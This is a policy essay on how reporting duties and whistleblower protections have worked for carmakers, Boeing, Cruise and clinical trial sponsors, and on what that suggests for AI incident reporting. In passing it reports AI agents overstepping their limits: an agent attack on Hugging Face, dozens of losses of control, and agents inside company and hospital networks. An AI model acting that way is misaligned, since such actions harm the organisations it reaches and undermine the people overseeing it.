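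The shared fate that made INPO work is the hardest condition to reproduce in AI. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one company's scandal could increase another's sales. The oil spill commission expected similar problems in oil drilling, where companies guard their technology and worry that cooperation could break competition law.

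Still, one AI developer's actions affect the others more than they did a year earlier. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face led California to propose an emergency shutdown power that would also apply to OpenAI's rivals. A serious accident at any developer could bring much harsher rules for all of them. Nuclear executives came to see their own position in roughly the same way.

But INPO covered every nuclear utility in the country, while the Forum's members in May 2026 did not include xAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies, but it cannot make them join. Insurers helped keep the utilities in INPO. They would have less leverage over AI developers if they could not cover a catastrophic incident, and Anthropic has told its investors that insurers may be unable to do so.

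The Forum could make its claims easier to believe, with little effort, by publishing each year the number of warnings in each category, the number of members that sent at least one, and the typical delay between a discovery and a warning. These figures would not help an attacker, and they would give legislators some evidence on whether developers voluntarily tell each other about near misses, as the Forum argues they will.

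## How have reporting duties been enforced in other industries?

AI companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum by agreement, and no official can fine them for holding something back. A legal duty to report usually comes with penalties. American regulators have enforced such duties against carmakers, Boeing and the robotaxi company Cruise. But sponsors of clinical trials have missed thousands of legal deadlines for posting results, and none appears to have paid a fine.

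### Honda's missing death and injury claims

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after faulty Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers led to more than 200 deaths. Since 2003 carmakers have had to send quarterly early-warning reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They must list each claim or notice that blames a possible defect for a death or injury. They must also give totals for complaints, warranty claims and property damage, and send copies of technicians' reports.

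Honda failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015). In its reply to the regulator, Honda (2014) said it lost 431 of the claims through poor data entry and faulty coding. Many of these had begun as phone calls. When a letter followed, staff often failed to enter its date, and the software reported only claims with that date.

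Honda left out the other 1,298 claims, about three-quarters of those missing, because of how it read the law. The company had to report a "notice received by a manufacturer", and it decided that this excluded documents its own investigators had sought out, such as police reports.

One of the missing claims concerned Ashley Parham, who died in Oklahoma in 2009 when the airbag in her Honda exploded. Honda described her death to NHTSA that September in a separate list of ruptured airbags, but never entered it in the early-warning system. Nobody at the agency compared the list with the early-warning records until more than two years later.

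There were signs that Honda's reports were incomplete. A Honda employee noticed a recording problem in 2011. Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that some airbag deaths and injuries had no matching reports, and they telephoned Honda about this in January 2012. Honda promised to investigate and report back but did not, and NHTSA did not pursue it. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, later compared carmakers' reports for 2013 and found that General Motors had reported 1,716 death and injury claims, Toyota 1,774 and Honda 28.

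In September 2014, as Takata's exploding airbags were becoming a national scandal, Honda finally hired a law firm to audit its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In October it told NHTSA what the audit was finding, and the agency opened an investigation at the end of that month. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* two months later, Honda admitted breaking the law and agreed to pay $35 million for leaving out death and injury claims and another $35 million for leaving out warranty claims. It also had to supply the missing data, train its staff and pay for two outside audits, which it could not keep secret.

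Honda's first fine was about $20,000 for each death or injury claim it failed to report. Its fines totaled $70 million, about 0.06% of its revenue of roughly $115 billion in the previous financial year.

### GM's ignition switch

GM broke a different rule by taking about 20 months to report a safety defect to NHTSA. A carmaker must report a defect within five working days of deciding that one of its cars has one.

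The defect was an ignition switch that turned too easily, which GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could switch off the engine, and the airbags might then fail to open in a crash. The company later rejected an improvement to the key that cost less than a dollar a car. By spring 2012, staff investigating fatal crashes had linked the switch to the airbags' failure to open, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. Some supervisors and company lawyers also knew about the link.

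GM's staff kept their inquiry into faulty ignition switches "offline", outside the normal recall process, until the company could fully explain and handle the problem. This helped them delay reporting, because the five working days a carmaker has to notify the US road safety regulator start only when it decides that a defect affects safety. The SEC's rule for cyber incidents has the same weakness, since its four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material.

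A lawsuit helped to expose the defect. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that an expert for a law firm suing GM X-rayed two switches from different years and found that they differed. GM had changed the part without its own investigators knowing. Even then, the committee that decided on recalls did not immediately hear about the deaths, so it waited several more months.

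General Motors (GM) notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration of an ignition-switch defect on 7 February 2014. The recall grew from about 619,000 cars to nearly 2.2 million in seven weeks. By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths caused by the defect, though the Transportation Department's inspector general had already linked more than 110 deaths to it.

The civil fine shows how much a cap can shrink a penalty. The law set a maximum of $7,000 for each violation and counted every car separately:

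2,190,934 cars × $7,000 = about $15.3 billion

The maximum penalty for a related series of violations was $35 million, and GM paid that amount in May 2014 under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014). This came to $16 a car, or about two hours of GM's revenue. GM paid another $441,000 for answering the regulator's questions late, at $7,000 a day.

The order's other terms were probably more useful. For a year GM had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety problem it was considering in cars already on the road. GM could no longer postpone a recall decision on the grounds that it hadn't found the exact cause or a remedy. It also had to retrain staff whom it had taught to avoid words such as "defect" when writing about problems.

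The criminal case cost GM much more. In September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, because it had assured customers that the cars were safe. GM's dealers had kept selling used cars with the bad switch, along with certificates that the ignition met safety standards. GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years and then dropped it. They did not charge any individual employees.

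### A regulator that relied on an "honor system"

From 2003 to 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 technical reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on cars it later recalled, but the agency missed the pattern. The inspector general explained why to the Senate in *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects* (Scovel, 2015).

Carmakers sorted their reports into 24 categories, although a typical car has more than 15,000 parts. GM filed one report of a switch failure under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and another under "Electrical". It filed a fatal crash under no category at all, even though a state trooper's report mentioned both the ignition switch and the airbags. Agency staff said some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

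NHTSA could inspect a company's records, but its officials told Scovel they never had. The director of the defects office said the office relied on the "honor system". As the workload grew, its requests for the documents behind companies' figures fell from an average of 23 a year to four. In 2004 the office discovered that a large maker of recreational vehicles had not been sending death and injury reports, and it did nothing for nearly a decade.

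In December 2015 Congress raised the cap on fines to $105 million, about a third of what the administration had asked for. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum for reporting violations is now $139,356,994, according to eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. GM took in about that much revenue every six and a half hours in 2024.

### What Cruise left out

NHTSA's rule for driverless cars was more specific. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 required companies to report certain crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day. The form called for a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash.

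On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed its first report the next day and an update on 11 October, but neither mentioned the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the first written report to mention it came on 3 November.

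Cruise had given NHTSA the full video before filing the first report. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) quotes the agency as saying it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested. California's two regulators learned of the dragging later.

| Agency | What Cruise told it at first | When it got the full video | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Written reports that left out the dragging | 3 October | $1.5 million fine and two years of extra reporting |
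| California Department of Motor Vehicles | By its account, a video that ended at the first stop; Cruise said it had played the whole video | 13 October | Took away Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October | $112,500 penalty |

The Department of Motor Vehicles said it first heard about the dragging from another government agency. Because officials shared information, they discovered within days that the company had not told the department about it.

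Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. Managers had planned to rely on the video to show it, but poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody described the part that officials had missed. The lawyers blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators.

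In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

The three fines totalled about $2.1 million. The largest is close to what daily penalties for the two incomplete reports would give. One went uncorrected for 31 days and the other for 23:

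(31 + 23) × $27,874 = about $1.5 million

The calculation uses today's maximum daily fine, and NHTSA didn't explain in the order how it chose the amount. If the agency did calculate it this way, a quick correction would have cost Cruise much less, which is a sensible incentive.

Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. The company suspended its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Newsday. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash was not the only cause.

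NHTSA has relaxed its reporting order. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes, and they no longer have to report some minor ones. A longer deadline makes an incomplete report harder to excuse, but Cruise's staff already knew what had happened, so a lack of time wasn't the problem there.

### What Boeing told one office and not another

Boeing's case concerned information that a regulator needed before a product went into service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much training pilots would need to move from older 737s to the new 737 MAX. Boeing wanted the FAA to accept a short computer course so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator time.

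The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing first told the FAA's training specialists that MCAS would work only in unusual high-speed turns. The company later expanded it to work at much lower speeds. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He didn't correct the information Boeing had given the FAA. In January 2017 he reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training report, and the report published that July did not mention it.

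Airlines' manuals and training materials also left out MCAS. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

According to Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors, other Boeing employees had described the expanded MCAS software to the FAA engineers who were checking whether the aircraft was fit to fly. The FAA's training specialists learned of the change only after the first crash, almost two years after Forkner did. Boeing misled the officials who decided on training, but it didn't hide MCAS from the whole agency.

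Boeing was also slow to share the evidence with the FAA. It gave Forkner's messages to the Justice Department early in 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until October, while the agency was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

The criminal case took almost five years:

1. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines.
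2. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him enough about the software and that he was a scapegoat.
3. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a MAX in flight, prosecutors said that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme.
4. Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but in December a judge rejected the deal, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor.
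5. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge. Boeing promised to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including another $243.6 million penalty and more money for victims' families.
6. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that he doubted this served the public interest but that he had no power to refuse. Victims' families then challenged the dismissal.

Boeing was never convicted. Prosecutors based the original $243.6 million penalty on what the company had saved by avoiding simulator training, so the penalty only took away its gain from the deception.

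In December 2020, before the case was over, Congress passed a law requiring aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can alter a flight without the pilot's command.

### Clinical trials with no results

If a sponsor doesn't publish a clinical trial that found a drug useless or harmful, doctors may prescribe the drug based only on the favourable trials. A 2007 law requires sponsors of many American trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and usually to post summary results there within a year of collecting the main data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine late sponsors, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can withhold grants.

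DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), writing in *The Lancet*, checked compliance by comparing each trial's completion date in the register with the date its sponsor submitted results. Of 4,209 trials that were due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported either on time or late. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials complied more often than those with few. Compliance had not been improving.

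In 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general reported on 72 trials funded or run by the NIH. Sponsors of 37 had submitted results late or not at all, and the NIH had kept funding some of the same researchers. The two studies covered different kinds of trial, so comparing them can't show whether compliance rose or fell.

The law originally allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, starting 30 days after a formal notice. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $3.4 million for one trial. But the FDA didn't send its first formal notice until April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Before then it had sent only preliminary warnings, and it said most sponsors complied after receiving one. Warnings require few resources, so the FDA could have sent many more.

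### Missing reports are hard to notice without a list

Reporting rules seem to fail when nobody checks for missing reports. Honda's case supports this, although NHTSA's staff noticed some missing claims. The rule then failed for almost three more years because nobody followed up. Clinical trials show more clearly that checking isn't enough. Anyone can see which sponsors are late, yet more than a third of the trials due to report had no results when DeVito and colleagues looked.

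NHTSA caught Cruise because it had the video as well as the company's written account. In Boeing's case, one FAA office had information that would have shown another office's report to be wrong, but the two did not compare what they knew. GM's delay was harder to detect because outsiders could not know that the company's investigators had linked the switch to the airbags. Inspecting GM's internal files might have revealed this.

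Regulators can therefore check compliance most easily when they have their own list of the reports they should receive. California will know when an AI developer's quarterly summary is due, as the FDA knows when trial results are due. But it has no list of AI incidents, so a company could fail to report one without the state noticing, as happened with Honda and its regulator.

### How much the fines hurt

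The fines for reporting failures were mostly tiny compared with the companies that paid them.

| Case | Penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, NHTSA fine | $1.5 million | 0.001% (GM's revenue) |
| GM, civil fine | $35 million | 0.02% |
| Honda, civil fines | $70 million | 0.06% |
| Boeing, 2021 criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 0.4% |
| GM, criminal forfeiture | $900 million | 0.6% |
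| Clinical trial sponsors | None known | 0% |

The table shows each penalty as a share of the company's revenue in the last full financial year before the penalty. An AI developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.005% of that revenue for one violation of California's SB 53, or about 26 minutes of sales. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of revenue, is a far larger share than any in the table.

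These cases suggest, but don't prove, that small fines don't change large companies. Honda and GM did improve their reporting, but they had also faced congressional hearings, lawsuits and public anger, so the effect of the fines can't be separated from those pressures. GM carried out 84 recalls in 2014, the year before it forfeited the $900 million. The clinical trials offer no evidence about the size of fines, because the FDA didn't use them. The prospect of a small fine didn't deter Honda or GM, though. Both companies broke rules that carried a known maximum penalty, which was small for companies of their size.

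A fine can also come with terms that give the regulator more information about the company. NHTSA's orders required audits of Honda, monthly lists of problems from GM and regular safety reports from Cruise. Without the companies' agreement, NHTSA might have spent years in court trying to get the same information.

### Punishing lies and punishing silence

The heaviest penalties went to companies that misled someone. GM paid $35 million for telling NHTSA late, but it forfeited about $900 million in the criminal case, which included misleading presentations to the regulator and false assurances to customers. Prosecutors also charged Boeing over half-truths and Cruise over a false report. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims and received only civil penalties for it, although the Center for Auto Safety had asked for a criminal investigation. Sponsors that failed to report trial results have paid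 no penalties.

Similarly, under securities law, a company that says nothing about a matter often breaks no rule. California's suit against OpenAI is based partly on allegedly misleading statements.

A failure to report can be easier to prove than a false statement. NHTSA settled with Honda in only two months because the law required specific reports and Honda hadn't sent them. The agency didn't have to show what Honda's managers intended. The case against Boeing depended on who knew what and whom they told, and the only individual tried was acquitted. Failures to report are easy to punish when a rule clearly specifies what a company must send and when. SB 53 has such a rule for quarterly summaries, but its definition of a critical safety incident is far more open to dispute.

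A rule that punishes lies more harshly than silence can also encourage companies to write less. Cruise got into trouble for a report that described the start of a crash but not the end. A company that filed only a date and a location would have given prosecutors less to call false. NHTSA guarded against this by asking on its form for details from after the crash. Regulators could likewise use AI incident forms to ask what an agent did after staff first tried to stop it. California and New York ask only for a plain statement of the incident.

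### Losing permission to operate

Cruise and Boeing lost far more from being unable to operate than from any fine. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding of the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, about 75 times its later criminal penalty. California stopped Cruise's driverless cars about three weeks after the crash, almost a year before NHTSA announced its fine.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX because two of the aircraft had crashed, and would have done so even if Boeing had been completely honest. California's order against Cruise cited both the danger of the cars and misrepresentation of safety information, so it is a better example of a company losing permission to operate over what it told officials.

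Carmakers hold no operating permit comparable to Cruise's, so NHTSA could not have shut down Honda or GM for late reports. For clinical trials, the nearest equivalent is research funding, which the NIH seldom withheld. Very severe penalties can be hard to use. If a regulator stopped a hospital's research because one team posted its results late, patients in other trials would suffer. California could stop Cruise without stranding its passengers, who had other ways to get home. A state that ordered a leading AI model offline would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that relied on it, so officials might hesitate to do so over a late report. They could instead suspend a company's riskiest tests, or its permission to release new models, until it supplied the missing information.

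### The cases that nobody found

All these lessons come from a biased sample. The cases against Honda, GM, Cruise and Boeing are famous because somebody found out, and usually because people had been hurt. Companies that successfully hid a defect, or that reported a problem on time and fixed it before anyone noticed, do not appear in the record. So the cases show how enforcement worked after a discovery, but not how often companies obey the rules or get away with breaking them.

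The clinical trial figures are the exception, because sponsors register trials before anyone knows the results. Researchers can therefore count the missing reports as well as the filed ones, although they still can't count unregistered trials. They found that most sponsors had missed the reporting deadline, and that few of these failures caused a scandal.

AI incidents may be even harder to discover than car defects. Crash survivors and the families of people killed often hire a lawyer, and the wrecked car remains as evidence. A company may never notice that an AI agent entered its server, and its access records may be gone a few months later.

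## How does withheld information come out?

Outsiders usually learn what a company has withheld from someone who already has part of the evidence and doesn't need the company's consent to investigate. Hugging Face's own staff caught an intruder, reporters noticed passing mentions of the FDA's hidden device reports, and California used a subpoena to get OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control.

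Outside researchers can uncover withheld information by testing the product. In 2013 a small team at West Virginia University drove two diesel Volkswagens with measuring equipment on board and found that they released up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Researchers can test a released AI model in much the same way, but not one that only the developer's staff use. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved an unreleased model in an internal test.

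Legislators can demand internal records. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. But investigators need to know what to ask for, and often only an employee knows which file matters. GM's staff kept their ignition-switch inquiry outside the recall process, so an official who had asked only for the recall files would have missed it.

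Employees also see near misses, which leave no victim to complain. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came out between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed out or given different duties for speaking up.

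### The right to warn

In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The group asked AI companies to accept four principles:

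1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with benefits they have already earned.
2. It will give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the right expertise.
3. It will let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
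4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the signatories' proposal, once an anonymous process exists, staff would first take confidential information to the board, regulators and the independent organisation, in no set order, and make it public only if that failed. Until then, they would remain free to go straight to the public.

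The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them didn't involve breaking the law.

The fourth principle could expose a company's technology, but an employee can often reveal a danger without disclosing trade secrets. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Deciding when the other processes have "failed" is harder, because an impatient employee might think so after a week and a company might never agree. A deadline would settle this, as it does for disclosing software flaws.

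### The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements. Their lawyers followed with a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July, a copy of which Law360 hosts. The lawyers alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. They also objected that the ban on disparagement had no exception for reports to the SEC, and asked the commissioners to approve an investigation immediately.

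SEC rules forbid impeding anyone from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rules also apply to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards.

An OpenAI spokeswoman, quoted in Heise's *OpenAI*, said that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. That dealt with only part of the complaint. On 1 August, the Republican senator Grassley (2024) asked the company whether it had removed the restrictive terms from all its agreements, and how many employees had sought permission to give federal authorities information. Any number above zero would suggest that staff thought they needed permission. OpenAI does not appear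 to have published an answer.

The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to their complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Press coverage led OpenAI to change its exit terms, but by early December 2026 the SEC did not appear to have announced a case over the complaint.

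Penalties for such agreements have also shrunk. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023. Foot Locker paid $148,000 in May 2026. That was $1,000 for each of 148 agreements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

### Whom the law protects

An employee thinking of reporting a danger today has several laws to consider, and a federal bill that would add another.

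| Law | Who has protection | Which concerns | Whom they may tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees |
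| New York labour law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Lawbreaking; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Varies by country; the employer must justify a dismissal |
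| SEC rules | Employees who report to the SEC | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay; separately, a possible award |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal leading AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

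SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It depends on the employee's job, so an engineer who maintains the computers and happens to see an agent escape may not qualify, though general California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. The act's list of recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports. Its rules for internal reporting are better. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously and must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an anonymised yearly report on employees' disclosures.

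Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting warnings about dangers only if those dangers meet the act's high bar for a catastrophe, though it also protects reports that a company broke the act. Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI became worried in May 2026, when the company first noticed irregular activity by its agents. State officials later decided that even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so a careful lawyer could hardly have promised her that the act would protect an earlier warning. The federal bill would require only that she reasonably believed OpenAI was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

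The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model developer can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before that, the tool offered anonymity but no sure protection against dismissal. The directive also sets an order of recipients close to the letter's. People may go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, or immediately if there is an imminent danger to the public. Staff in San Francisco can use the tool, but they probably couldn't rely on European law if their employer fired them there.

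The American laws don't clearly protect an employee who warns a victim abroad. SB 53 covers disclosures to a "federal authority", which presumably means an American one, so an employee who had told Australia about the Medicare breach while OpenAI was still silent could not have counted on its protection.

Talking to outside experts is also risky. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had sent three outside researchers a safety planning document for comment, after removing the sensitive parts. The letter's "independent organisation" would have given him somewhere to send it, but none of the laws in the table names such a body as a recipient.

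### The federal bill

Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the Secretary made no decision within 180 days. Companies could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

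In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Mollenkamp reported on 17 November, in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026), that Congress was still expected to take up the defence bill before the end of the year. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

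In October three members of the House proposed another bill, which would protect whistleblowers at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill would cover most AI developers. States can also act, but a Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

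### Paying for tips

The SEC pays people for information under a programme that Congress created in 2010:

1. A person voluntarily gives the SEC original information about a possible securities violation. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous must use a lawyer.
2. The SEC brings a successful case that leads to more than $1 million in sanctions.
3. It posts the case on its website, and people who think their tips helped can claim an award.
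4. It pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, depending largely on how useful the information was.

Suppose the SEC orders a developer to pay $20 million for lying to investors about how it monitors its agents, and collects $15 million:

- Lowest award: 10% × $15 million = $1.5 million
- Highest award: 30% × $15 million = $4.5 million

An employee who gave up $2 million of equity to speak, as Kokotajlo was ready to do, would need the SEC to collect about $6.7 million to break even at the highest award rate, or $20 million at the lowest. The employee would receive nothing from a penalty the size of Foot Locker's. The SEC also pays nothing for late tips. In August 2026 the SEC (2026) refused a claimant whose tip arrived about 30 months after the agency posted the case.

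Awards do seem to help expose fraud. In American health care, employees who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the alleged frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries, and saw no sign that frivolous cases were more common in health care. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so awards may not explain the whole gap. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that first became subject to paid tips under the SEC programme with companies already subject to them under state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud in the first group by 12% to 22%.

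British financial regulators found no evidence in 2014 that awards improved the number or quality of tips, but the SEC's award programme was then only about three years old. The programme does attract weak tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the almost 25,000 tips the SEC received in the 2024 financial year. Repeat senders are easy to spot, so they seem more a nuisance than a reason to abandon awards. Staff still have to sort the rest, and Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) describes an SEC with a smaller workforce.

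An award is 10% to 30% of the penalty, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law gets nothing. Copying the SEC's programme in California would do little, because SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation doesn't exceed the SEC's threshold for an award. Awards can work for safety where the law imposes a clear duty. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. AI developers have no comparable duty to recall a dangerous model. Awards might also tempt an employee to delay reporting a small problem until it became a large violation, even though an early warning would be more useful. For most AI safety concerns, secure protection against dismissal looks more valuable than an award.

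### What companies can fairly object to

An employee who publishes a training method may give a competitor the results of years of work, and one who explains how testers got past a safeguard may help an attacker. A confidential report to a government avoids most of this harm if officials can keep it secure. American trade-secret law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend that immunity to reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken, which would match the federal bill's definition of a protected concern.

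Employees can also be wrong. Someone who sees a failed test may not know that another team fixed the fault the next day, and the company could lose customers over a public alarm before anyone corrected it. A technically competent official could check with the company. The law can allow for honest mistakes by requiring only that the employee's belief be reasonable, as SB 53 and the federal bill both do.

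A company also needs to be able to dismiss someone who has raised a concern if it has a legitimate reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53's sensible rule for such disputes, once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

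Some warnings don't need a confidential channel. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade", which added to the pressure on lawmakers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A prediction like this reveals no trade secret, and a company has no good reason to forbid it. But it gives an inspector nothing to check, unlike a confidential report about one failed safeguard.

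The best first channel for that kind of report is a government office that can test the claim and doesn't require the employee to show that anyone broke the law. The EU's AI Office comes closest because it can examine the model, although European law protects only reports about breaches. If the office doesn't act adequately within a fixed period, the employee should be free to describe the danger publicly without revealing trade secrets. Three months would be reasonable for a weak safety test but far too long when an AI agent is inside a hospital's network. In that case, the law should let the employee warn the hospital directly.
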